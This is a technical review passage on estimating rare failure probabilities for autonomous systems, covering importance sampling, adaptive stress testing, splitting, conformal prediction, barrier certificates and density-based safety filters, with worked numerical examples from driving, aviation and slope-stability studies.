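Without a reliable equation, the developer needs another source of information about extremes. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, study models that fit ordinary data well but have larger errors in extreme cases missing from the data. They prove that the distance between the predicted and true distributions of outcomes is at least the net error from extreme cases minus the net error from ordinary cases, each weighted by how often those cases occur. Fitting ordinary data better therefore cannot remove the problem. If extremes have a probability of 1 in 1,000, a dataset of up to 51 samples has at least a 95 percent chance of containing none.

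Chang and Sapsis's method, η-learning, adds a requirement during training that some quantity, such as the height of the largest wave, follows a specified distribution. This distribution can come from theory, from data without the labels needed for ordinary training, or from an assumption. The trained model can then generate events more extreme than any in its data. They demonstrate the method on five problems whose training data contained no extremes of interest, and their applications include real rainfall data.

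A developer could use the method to explore what an unseen failure might look like and use the results to choose tests. The method cannot provide independent evidence of how often failures happen, because the developer assumes the failure rate. If the developer specifies a distribution in which one run in a million ends in a collision, a well-trained model will produce about one collision per million runs. With the risk equation, the failure rate is instead derived from the dynamics.

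### How extrapolation misjudges the tail

A study of landslides shows how much the choice of extrapolation can matter. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026) modelled a 3 m high slope whose soil strength varied randomly from place to place. For each random sample of the soil, they calculated a factor of safety, which is the number by which the soil's strength could be divided before the slope failed. A slope fails if its factor is below 1, and only one of 1,000 ordinary samples did.

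The comparison method was importance sampling, which simulates more cases near failure and then corrects for the oversampling. Of 300 such samples, 128 failed.

| Method | Estimated failures per 10,000 slopes |
|---|---|
| Counting failures in the 1,000 ordinary samples | 10 (95% interval 1.8 to 56) |
| Lognormal curve fitted to the same samples | 24 |
| Linear model fitted to the same samples | 16 |
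| Importance sampling | 9.1 (95% interval 6.5 to 12) |
| Linear model fitted to the ordinary and importance samples | 6.7 |
| Simplified Bishop method | 1.1 |

The lognormal curve overestimated the risk by a factor of 2.7 relative to importance sampling, and the linear model by a factor of 1.7. For a weaker soil, where 11.3 percent of the samples failed, the same type of curve gave 12.2 percent. A curve that fits well where failures are common can therefore be inaccurate where they are rare. Both errors were overestimates because the true tail was thinner than the fitted one. If the true tail had been thicker than the fitted one, the same procedure would have underestimated the risk.

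The simplified Bishop method, a traditional engineering calculation, underestimated the failure probability by a factor of 8.3. Its factors of safety were typically only about 3 percent higher than those from the main model and followed them closely from sample to sample, but a small shift in a distribution can remove most of a thin tail.

The importance-sampling figure also comes from a model rather than from measurements of real slopes. Importance sampling reduces the error from having too few failures, but not errors in the model that produces them. Robjanghvad and Youwai estimate that random errors of about 3 percent in their model could inflate a failure probability near 1 in 1,000 by up to a factor of two.

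### What the dynamics have to include

The risk equation replaces failure data with knowledge of the dynamics, but safe data can supply this knowledge only for the conditions they cover. In ordinary driving, the sideways force from a car's tyres is roughly proportional to their slip angle, but it levels off near the limit of grip. A model fitted to gentle driving might extend the proportional relationship to emergency manoeuvres and greatly underestimate the risk. Training the network to satisfy the equation at more points would not correct this, because the equation itself would be wrong.

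In its basic form, the method also requires a fully observed state. Suppose the random walk has a hidden drift that stays fixed during each run. In half the runs it is 0.5 per unit of time towards zero, and in the other half 0.5 away from zero. The average drift is zero, so a developer who knew only the average would calculate a risk of 0.32 from x = 3 over T = 9. The actual risk is 0.82 when the drift is towards zero and 0.04 when it is away from zero, or 0.43 overall. If the developer could measure the drift, adding it to the state would give the correct risk for each run.

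Sudden events, such as a child stepping out from behind a bus 12 m ahead of a car, are harder to include because the noise in this equation moves the state only gradually. A more general equation can include them, but the developer has to supply their rate. A log with no such events gives only an upper limit on that rate, by the same 3/n rule that applies to counting failures.

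## Simulating failures that the data lack

In a simulator, a developer can crash a car as often as necessary without hurting anyone. The developer only has to run the simulator, so it can be a large program that can't be written as a solvable equation. But if it produces traffic, weather and sensor errors at their everyday frequencies, it produces failures about as rarely as real driving does. The methods below make failures more frequent, and some then correct for the increase.

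*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any input that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of everyday conditions. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system fails overall.

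Engineers can learn what to repair from a failure found by search, but not how often it would happen. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a method that changes the movements of other road users in recorded scenes to make a self-driving system fail. It increased collisions by 376 percent, and retraining on the changed scenes then reduced them to 17.7 percent of cases. Dietterich notes that these collision rates are much higher than those expected in normal driving.

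### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. At each time step, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn, and the system under test responds. The algorithm's reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If the run ends in a failure, the algorithm also receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the run's distance from failure, which guides it towards near misses.

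Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances earns the highest total reward. For example, a car might hit an obstacle if its radar misses three scans in a row, each with probability 0.1, or if a tyre bursts, with probability 10⁻⁵. The log probability is −6.9 for the three missed scans together and −11.5 for the burst tyre, so the missed scans earn the higher reward.

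Lee and colleagues searched for failures in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search could not read or reset the software's internal state, so it chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator instead. Because the same seeds always reproduce the same run, the search could return to an earlier moment and try a different continuation.

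In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and followed the same climb rate, a rare problem that the developers knew about and were working on.

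The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then chose the disturbances, so the 18 percent is not an estimate of risk. In nearly six million randomly simulated encounters with a later prototype, the rate was about 0.017 percent. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so they do not demonstrate safety. A better search can reduce this problem. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search used in the earlier work, and it did so more efficiently.

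### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often failures happen by making them common in the simulator and giving each one less weight. Let p(x) be the probability of a set of conditions x in everyday use, and q(x) its probability in the simulator. The developer runs n simulations with conditions drawn from q and sets f to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

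Each simulated failure is weighted by p/q, where p is the probability of its condition on the road and q is the probability of that condition in the simulator. If a condition is a thousand times as common in the simulator as on the road, each failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a child steps out from behind a bus in 1 of 10,000 passes, and the developer puts a child in half of 1,000 simulated passes. If the car hits the child in 400 of those 500 runs and never fails otherwise, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated risk per pass is 400 × 0.0002/1,000 = 8 × 10⁻⁵.

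The standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the weighted results. Here 40 percent of the results are 0.0002 and the rest are zero, so s is 0.0002 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, about 4 percent of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 8.3 million runs for the same precision.

### When the sampling misses a failure region

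The standard error can be small even when the estimate is badly wrong. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a variable with two separate failure regions. For example, suppose a disturbance x follows a standard normal distribution, and a system fails if x is above 5 or below −4.5. The two regions have probabilities of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶.

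A developer who knows only about the failures above 5 might sample from a normal distribution centred at 5. About half the runs then fail, and each run has weight e^(12.5 − 5x). The table compares three ways to use 10,000 runs.

| Sampling distribution | Typical estimate | Standard error, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday distribution | 0, because 96% of such tests contain no failure | None can be calculated |
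| Centred at 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4% |
| Half centred at 5, half at −4.5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1% |

The second estimate is about 13 times too low, yet its standard error looks slightly better than that of the correct one. More runs would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. In contrast, a developer who saw no failures in ordinary simulation could still get a valid but loose upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ from the 3/n rule.

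The formula is still unbiased. A run sampled around 5 falls below −4.5 with probability about 10⁻²¹, and its weight is then more than 10¹⁵. Such runs would bring the long-run average up to the correct value, but in practice a developer will never see one.

### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The developer chooses a score that rises as the system gets closer to failure, such as the negative of the smallest gap between two cars. After a first batch of ordinary runs, the algorithm keeps the 10 percent with the highest scores and generates new runs that score at least as high as the lowest of those. It repeats this until many runs fail.

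If F₁, F₂, …, F_L are the successive events, each contained in the one before and the last being failure, the probability of failure is

P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_(L−1))

Five steps, each with a probability of 0.1, give a combined probability of 10⁻⁵. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating this probability takes about 100,000 runs, at 20,000 per step, while ordinary simulation needs ten million for a 10 percent error.

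The result depends on the score. In the example with two failure regions, using x as the score would lead the algorithm to the region at 5 and give the same wrong answer, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. *SCARCE* instead learns a score from labelled examples, but these must include failures. Its guarantee also limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, while a safety claim needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below it. *SCARCE* also applies splitting to language models to estimate how often users would get past a model's safety rules.

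### Upper bounds from regions not yet ruled out

Arief and colleagues avoid underestimation by counting every condition as a failure until the simulations rule it out. They assume that if a set of disturbances causes a failure, the system still fails if any of them becomes more extreme, so a safe run means that all milder conditions are safe too. For instance, if a car avoids a collision when the car in front brakes at 4 m/s² and its sensors are delayed by half a second, it must also be safe with gentler braking and a shorter delay.

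The method first collects safe and failed runs, and uses the safe ones to mark out the conditions that the assumption rules out. A neural network then learns a simpler boundary, which the method adjusts until everything on its safe side has been ruled out. Finally, an optimiser finds the most probable point in each part of the remaining region, and importance sampling uses these points as centres. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability, apart from sampling error.

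In the example with two failure regions, we can apply the assumption separately above and below zero. If runs at 4.8 and −4.2 were safe, we would count everything beyond those points as possible failures and get a bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, nearly four times the true value. If the developer had tried nothing below zero, the whole negative half would count as failures and the bound would be above 0.5. A bound that large would make the missing data obvious, unlike an estimate from ordinary importance sampling.

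Arief and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional problem with two main failure points and probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁴. They compared it with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the sampling distribution towards the failures found so far. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one of the two points and underestimated the probability by about half, although its apparent error was below 5 percent in most cases. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 percent too low. The new method's upper and lower bounds always contained the true value.

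They also simulated a car following another for 60 seconds, with the lead car changing its acceleration at random every four seconds. In the setting they timed, the new method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to judge whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸. They estimated that ordinary simulation would take 3.7 months.

This driving problem satisfies the assumption only approximately, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it. The following car also used a fixed formula rather than a learned controller. A learned controller could respond correctly to hard braking but misjudge a gentler stop, so a safe run with hard braking would wrongly rule out a failure in the gentler stop.

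### Bounds with limited weights

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of initial states that a simplified model predicts are safe, and bounds the probability of failure from this set in a more detailed simulation. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the failure region.

Their method draws a share α of the runs from a distribution concentrated on suspected failures and the rest from the everyday distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which makes a finite-sample guarantee possible. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

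Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where N is the number of runs, Z̄ is the average weighted result and V is its sample variance. The last term allows for failures that the runs may have missed.

This protection requires many runs when failures are very rare. At 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 8.6W/N, so even if no run fails, the bound is nearly three times the 3/n bound, or more. If a developer in the two-region example drew half of 10,000 runs from the everyday distribution and half from around 5, the bound would usually be 1.7 × 10⁻³, which is valid but more than 400 times the true probability. Certifying a failure probability of one in a million would take at least 8.6 million runs.

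The method is more useful for common failures, and both of the published tests had failure rates of about 1 percent. For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure rate, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary simulation and a reference value of 0.0137. The improvement is small, and the result gives little evidence about failures as rare as one in a million.

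### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

Moss and colleagues applied their method to a neural network meant to help an aircraft land itself by detecting runways in camera images. A flight simulator generated the images from two variables, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The method fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the test results and used it to choose further tests. Some tests explored areas where the model's predictions were uncertain, some refined the boundary between success and failure, and others sampled likely failures.

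The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 chosen tests (57.2 percent). Weighting each test by the assumed frequency of its approach gives an estimated 0.58 percent probability of a missed detection, so the same number of tests sampled at random from everyday approaches would have produced about six misses. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests. It applies to one image and is not the probability of a failed landing.

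Nobody knows the true failure probability of this detector, but on three simpler problems with known answers, the method's average error was below 1 percent. In a further test on one of these problems, which had two separate failure regions, refining boundaries alone gave an average error of 94 percent because, without exploration, the search could get stuck on one region. Combining all three kinds of test reduced the error to 3.6 percent.

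### Dense reinforcement learning for vehicle tests

Traffic has many more variables than an approach to a runway. Dense reinforcement learning, a method published in 2023, trains simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments and otherwise behave like ordinary traffic. Importance weights correct for the extra danger. Most moments in traffic cannot lead to a crash soon, so the method removes them from the training data. In one training task, it removed 99.3 percent of the steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, which standard reinforcement learning on all the data failed to achieve.

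In a simulation of 400 m of two-lane highway, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻³ per test. Estimating the original rate to within 30 percent took an average of 91,000 tests in this traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The weighted results agreed with those of 234 million ordinary simulations, within the precision of the test. An alternative training scheme caused more crashes but underestimated the true crash rate, so causing many crashes does not show that an estimate is correct.

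The developers then drove a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, in virtual traffic on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban track, whereas ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests. These results include the real car's motion, but the tests could not show whether its sensors would have detected the other cars, because those cars were virtual.

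Even a moderately precise estimate can be enough to show that a system is unsafe. In a separate evaluation using simulation and one of the same tracks, Autoware passed 6 of 14 scenarios and had about three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the rate of average human drivers.

### Generative models that sample failures

Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic samples step by step. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a diffusion model generates sensor errors that could make a car crash at an intersection. Up to 21.34 percent of its samples caused a collision. Its failures also matched those from ordinary simulation better than the cross-entropy method's did. On a measure of how well samples fall where real failures are concentrated, it scored 0.89 and the cross-entropy method scored 0.64. This comparison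 was possible only because ordinary simulation had produced enough failures.

A controller can also use such samples while driving. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains smaller, faster models to predict which sensor errors could cause a collision, and a planner accounts for these errors in real time. In simulations of an intersection, the planner had fewer failures and delays than a standard driving formula. The paper leaves handling several approaching vehicles to future work.

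*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) connects these models to importance sampling. Exponential tilting multiplies a distribution by e^(λs), where s is a score for danger and λ sets the strength of the change. Tilting a standard normal distribution with s = x and λ = 5 gives the distribution centred at 5 from the earlier example, so tilting can also miss a failure region. A generative model used to find failures does not have to reproduce the true dynamics, because each proposal can be checked by running it on the separate system under test. Estimating how often failures happen is harder, because the weights require the probability of each sample, which a diffusion model does not directly provide.

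### What the simulator leaves out

All these estimates depend on the developer's assumptions about everyday conditions, and the standard error does not reflect mistakes in those assumptions. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) call a system a black box if its internal logic is unknown or too complicated to analyse, but they assume that the distribution of its inputs is known. In the bus example, if a child steps out in 1 in 1,000 passes instead of the assumed 1 in 10,000, the risk is ten times the estimate. In the two-region example, increasing the standard deviation of the disturbance by 10 percent makes failure more than six times as likely.

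A simulator can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The ACAS X simulations left out sensor noise, so they could not reveal failures caused by it. They also left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive. Lee and colleagues therefore expected some of the sudden manoeuvres their search found to be even rarer in reality.

Dietrich and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong assumption about braking, although only by comparing two models. They calculated a set of safe starting states for a car that could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated the car with braking of only 3 m/s². About 0.85 percent of the states in the set led to a collision. At 15 m/s, the weaker braking increases the stopping distance from about 14 m to 37.5 m.

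Measuring the gap between simulation and reality requires physical tests. Moss and colleagues suggest flying some of the simulated approaches that are safe to fly and comparing the detector's results with those from simulation. This would leave out approaches that are too dangerous to fly. Their simulations varied only two variables and left out weather and time of day, which could affect whether the detector sees the runway.

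Simulation can help with hidden variables if the builders know about them. They can place a child behind a bus, hide the child from the controller, and let the controller choose its own actions without hurting anyone. But if they train the simulator on a careful driver's log, it will reproduce the log's bias, and running it more often won't remove that bias.

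## Error bounds calibrated on held-out data

A learned safety filter usually gives each proposed action a score, higher for actions that look more dangerous, and blocks the action if its score reaches a threshold. The threshold is hard to choose because a neural network's scores may not match real probabilities. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using held-out data, which was not used in training, and bounds the probability of one kind of error no matter how inaccurate the network is. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, presents the method as a practical way to obtain guarantees for complex systems with learned components.

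### From ranks to a threshold

Suppose a developer has 19 held-out records of failures. The developer scores the unsafe action that led to each failure, then sets the filter's threshold at the lowest of the 19 scores. The filter will miss a new unsafe action only if that action scores below the threshold.

The 20 scores are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds when all 20 unsafe actions come independently from the same conditions and the developer fixed the scoring network beforehand. The new action then has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most 5 percent.

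For n recorded failures and a permitted miss rate δ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. The new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and a miss requires one of the lowest k. Therefore

P(miss) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ δ

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) uses the same argument for a different prediction problem and breaks ties between equal scores at random.

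The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even for a useless network. If the scores were random, the filter would meet a 5 percent limit on the miss rate by refusing about 95 percent of all actions, safe or not. With a better network, the filter can refuse fewer safe actions at the same miss rate.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the more common use, putting an interval around a prediction. Here the score is the size of the prediction error, and the interval extends on each side of the prediction by a high-ranking error from the held-out data. Jahanshahi and Chen set their error limit this way, using 99 recorded runs.

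### Why successes are not enough

A developer who has no failure data can apply the same method to safe actions. If the filter refuses only actions that score above the 95th lowest of 99 safe scores, it refuses a new safe action with probability at most 5 percent. This bounds false alarms but not misses, because the calculation includes no unsafe actions, and even a filter that accepts every action would meet the bound.

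A developer needs at least 1/δ − 1 recorded failures to bound the miss rate at δ, because k rounds down to zero with any fewer, leaving no threshold to use. A 5 percent limit requires 19 failures, a 1 percent limit 99, and a one-in-a-million limit 999,999. With no recorded failures, the developer can guarantee a low miss rate only by refusing every action.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied the miss bound to warning systems for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects, combining it with a simulator of the robot and its surroundings. When the recorded failures come from a simulator, the bound applies to real failures only if simulated and real failures are exchangeable.

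Successes are still useful for reducing false alarms. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe flights to calibrate a quadcopter's warning system, enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1/26, or 3.8 percent. Adding safe flights gave fewer false alarms than using either kind of data alone, with the same guarantee. The method uses all 25 unsafe flights both to build the score and to calibrate it. The paper also tested a standard classifier, which required setting aside 10 unsafe flights for calibration, too few to guarantee a miss rate below 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

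The failures also have to be separate events. A hundred video frames from one crash count as roughly one failure, because they are much more alike than frames from different crashes.

The miss rate is a share of unsafe proposals, not of all actions. If a controller proposes an unsafe action once in 10,000 steps and the filter misses 5 percent of these, the filter accepts an unsafe action about once in 200,000 steps. A modest δ can therefore be useful, but the developer needs separate evidence of how often the controller proposes unsafe actions.

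### What the probability covers

The 5 percent limit is an average over the whole procedure of collecting 19 failures, setting the threshold and meeting one new unsafe action. A particular set of 19 may give a filter with a higher miss rate. The filter's true miss rate exceeds 10 percent if none of the 19 scores falls among the lowest tenth of all unsafe scores, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5 percent. Developers who want 95 percent confidence that their own filter's miss rate is below 5 percent need 59 failures, with the threshold still at the lowest score.

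Like the error limit from Jahanshahi and Chen, the 5 percent limit is an average over situations, so it may not hold in fog. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no method can do much better without further assumptions. If a method guaranteed coverage at every exact value of a continuous measurement, whatever the distribution, its prediction intervals would be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate. An exact value almost never occurs twice, so the data cannot rule out an extreme outcome at that value, and the interval has to include it.

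A developer can get guarantees for broad groups of situations by calibrating a separate threshold for each group, which takes about 1/δ failures per group. With δ at 5 percent, calibrating for ten kinds of weather would take 190 failures.

This can also help with a hidden variable if investigators can determine its value after each failure. The variable is still hidden when the filter is running, so the filter has to apply the lowest of the groups' thresholds. This keeps its miss rate within the limit in every group but usually causes more false alarms.

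### When use differs from calibration

A move to a new city can change which unsafe actions are common. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x among unsafe actions in calibration, and q(x) the same probability in use. If q(x) is at most r times p(x) for every x, then

miss rate in use = Σ q(x) ≤ r Σ p(x) ≤ rδ

where both sums run over the situations in which the filter misses. (The last step holds on average over calibration sets.)

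Suppose a filter misses every unsafe action when a bus hides a child and catches all others. If such cases make up 1 percent of the recorded failures, its miss rate is 1 percent, within a limit of 2 percent. If they make up 20 percent of unsafe actions in the new city, the miss rate rises to 20 percent. Here r is 20, so the bound is 20 times the 2 percent limit, or 40 percent.

To keep the limit at 2 percent after this move, the developer would have to calibrate at 0.1 percent, which takes 999 failures instead of 49. About ten of them would involve a hidden child, and the threshold would be the lowest score among all 999. The filter would then prevent the controller from continuing past most parked buses, whether or not they hid a child.

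As with failure counts from test roads, there is no bound if a situation occurs in use but never in calibration.

The miss bound still holds if unsafe actions become more or less frequent, as long as they are the same kinds as before. But a new version of the controller may propose different unsafe actions on the same roads, so the developer has to recheck the calibration even if the surroundings have not changed.

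### Weighted and robust thresholds

If the developer knows how the conditions differ, weighted conformal prediction can adjust the threshold for the difference. Each recorded failure receives a weight proportional to q(x)/p(x), and the threshold depends on the weighted ranks. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), which applies related ideas to the control of physical systems, credits the method to Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019.

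For example, suppose 10 of 100 recorded failures happened at night, but half of the unsafe actions during use will happen at night. Each night-time failure gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime failure gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The recorded failures have a total weight of 100, so a new unsafe action at night accounts for 5/105, or 4.8 percent, of the combined weight. This uses up nearly all of a 5 percent allowance, so the threshold has to be the lowest recorded score. Without weights, it would be the fifth lowest.

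The method needs some failures from every condition in use. It also needs the ratio q(x)/p(x), which compares unsafe actions rather than ordinary driving. A developer can learn from ordinary recordings how much of the driving in a new city happens at night. But if more children play behind parked buses there, the recordings may look the same while unsafe actions at clear-looking buses become more common. To detect this change, the developer needs failures from the new city or another source of knowledge about it.

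In robust conformal prediction, the developer assumes only that the two distributions differ by at most a stated amount, so the exact ratio isn't needed. The developer then makes the threshold stricter to allow for the worst case. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses this method to predict during operation whether a system will violate its specification.

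One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is at most 3 percentage points, a filter calibrated at 2 percent has a miss rate of at most 5 percent in use. Calibrating at 2 percent takes 49 failures, compared with 19 at 5 percent. If the distance could be 5 points or more, no amount of calibration data can guarantee a 5 percent limit. The developer cannot choose the size of the shift, the amount of data and the permitted error independently. Another extension, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the threshold during operation.

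### Certificates for every distribution near the data

A barrier certificate can include a similar allowance. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, compute certificates from recorded transitions when the dynamics are unknown. Their barrier function B runs in the opposite direction to h, so larger values mean more danger. It is at most η at the permitted starting states and at least 1 at every unsafe state. If its expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

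1 − (η + cT)

Calculating c requires the expected value of B at the next step. Schön and colleagues estimate it from the recorded next states, with weights that depend on how similar each transition's starting state and action are to the current ones. They define an ambiguity set, which contains all dynamics within a chosen distance, or radius, of this estimate. The certificate must satisfy the condition for all of them. If the true dynamics are in the set, the guarantee holds even though the estimate is wrong.

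The test case was a simulated car that a neural network steers past a slower vehicle. With 1,000 recorded transitions and a radius of zero, which assumes the estimate is exact, the certificate guaranteed at least a 53.7 percent probability of staying safe over five time steps. At a radius of 0.021, the largest reported, the guaranteed probability was 5.07 percent.

Much of the conservatism can come from the barrier method itself. In a simpler test with a small radius, the best certificate guaranteed a 50.0 percent probability of safety, while simulations from one starting state gave 85 to 88 percent. The certificate covers all permitted starting states, so the comparison is not exact.

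The radius is hard to justify. Theoretical formulas for it tend to be too conservative to use, so developers often choose it by hand. A radius of 0.021 has no direct physical meaning, and a developer cannot easily tell whether it covers a wet road. The theory also assumes that the recorded data are spread evenly over all possible states and actions, including dangerous ones. Schön and colleagues expect the guarantees to extend to data from continuous runs, with a smaller effective sample size. Even so, a careful driver's log would leave out many of the states and actions that the certificate has to cover.

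### Staying where the data are dense

A controller can try to avoid unfamiliar conditions instead of allowing for them. A density model estimates how common each combination of state and action is in the training data, and a filter can reject actions whose estimated density is below a cutoff. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, point out that checking one step at a time is not enough, because a familiar action can lead to a state from which every continuation is unfamiliar.

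Suppose the density cutoff is 0.1 and a robot has two options. Action A has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where every further action has a density of 0.01. Action B has a density of 0.2 and leads to states where the robot can stay at 0.2 or above. A one-step filter accepts both. A Lyapunov density model assigns each action the lowest density the robot will encounter, starting with that action, if it chooses as well as possible from then on. This value is 0.01 for A and 0.2 for B, so a filter using these values accepts only B.

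Kang and colleagues work with the negative logarithm of the density, so high values mean unfamiliar actions. With P as the density and s′ as the next state, the model G satisfies

G(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) }

A computer can solve this equation by starting with G = −log P and repeatedly applying its right-hand side. Each round accounts for one more future step. If G(s, a) is at most −log c at the start, the controller can keep the density at c or above forever. The proof closely resembles the one for a barrier function, with unfamiliarity in place of physical danger.

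Setting the cutoff involves a trade-off. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) describes a simulated one-legged robot that fell over when the cutoff was too low, stood still when it was too high, and hopped to its target when it was in between. The region where the controller can stay at high density also depends on the data. In an unstable system that spirals outwards, this region was small when the data came from random actions, but covered most of the dense region when the data came from a stabilising controller.

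Developers have to learn G from the same limited data, so G can also be wrong in unfamiliar states. Kang and colleagues prove that a weaker guarantee still holds despite such errors. In tests on three simulated tasks, including blood glucose control, the learned model performed better than a one-step density limit.

Actions that are common in the training data can still be unsafe. Kang and colleagues note that staying close to that data does not guarantee accurate predictions. Hidden variables make the problem worse. In the earlier example from Jing and Nakahira, continuing past a bus is common in the log, so a density filter would probably accept it even for a controller that cannot see the child.

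Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use a learned density to look for unfamiliar states instead of avoiding them. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed description of the states the controller visits and can generate similar ones. They then build two barrier certificates on this description, one strict and one more permissive, which give a lower and an upper bound on the probability of violating the safety rules. The controller trains further from starting points likely to lead into the region where the two certificates disagree.

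For a simulated four-legged robot, this second phase narrowed the bounds from 11–41 percent to 9–18 percent, while ordinary further training left them at 20–45 percent. For a cart balancing a pole, the second phase narrowed the bounds from 21–48 percent to 10–15 percent.

These bounds are far too loose to certify a vehicle, partly because fitting a certificate to the data has a statistical cost. With k violations among N trajectories and d adjustable numbers in the certificate, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is

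(k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))) / N

Prashant and Easwaran use 1,000 trajectories and a δ of 0.001. For a certificate with 20 adjustable numbers, the formula would give a bound of 3.5 percent even with no violations. Counting failures for a fixed controller would give 0.7 percent at the same confidence. The bounds assume that the training trajectories represent those in deployment, so the method can narrow the bounds for the simulator but cannot show that they hold elsewhere.

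### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

Conformal calibration limits misses but not false alarms. The number of safe actions a filter refuses depends on its score and on the information used to compute it. In a November 2026 study of conservatism in latent filters, Mootz and colleagues measure the effect of this information using only logged actions labeled safe or unsafe.

A filter on a world model's latent cannot distinguish states that map to the same latent. When latents are continuous, few logged actions share exactly the same one, so these indistinguishable states are hard to find directly in the log. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe action.

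Suppose a log has 100 safe and 20 unsafe actions in three cells. The first cell contains 60 safe actions and no unsafe ones, the second 30 safe and 5 unsafe, and the third 10 safe and 15 unsafe. The overlap is 40 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse the second and third cells to catch every unsafe action, so it also refuses 40 safe ones.

The general proof uses the same counting argument. To accept no unsafe action in the log, such a filter must refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe actions in that cell. It therefore refuses at least the overlap, and refusing only these cells achieves that minimum.

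A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap indicates. The overlap also depends on cell size, so it is most useful for comparing latents at the same resolution.

### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three existing designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands in a random place, and only the camera images show where it is. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows.

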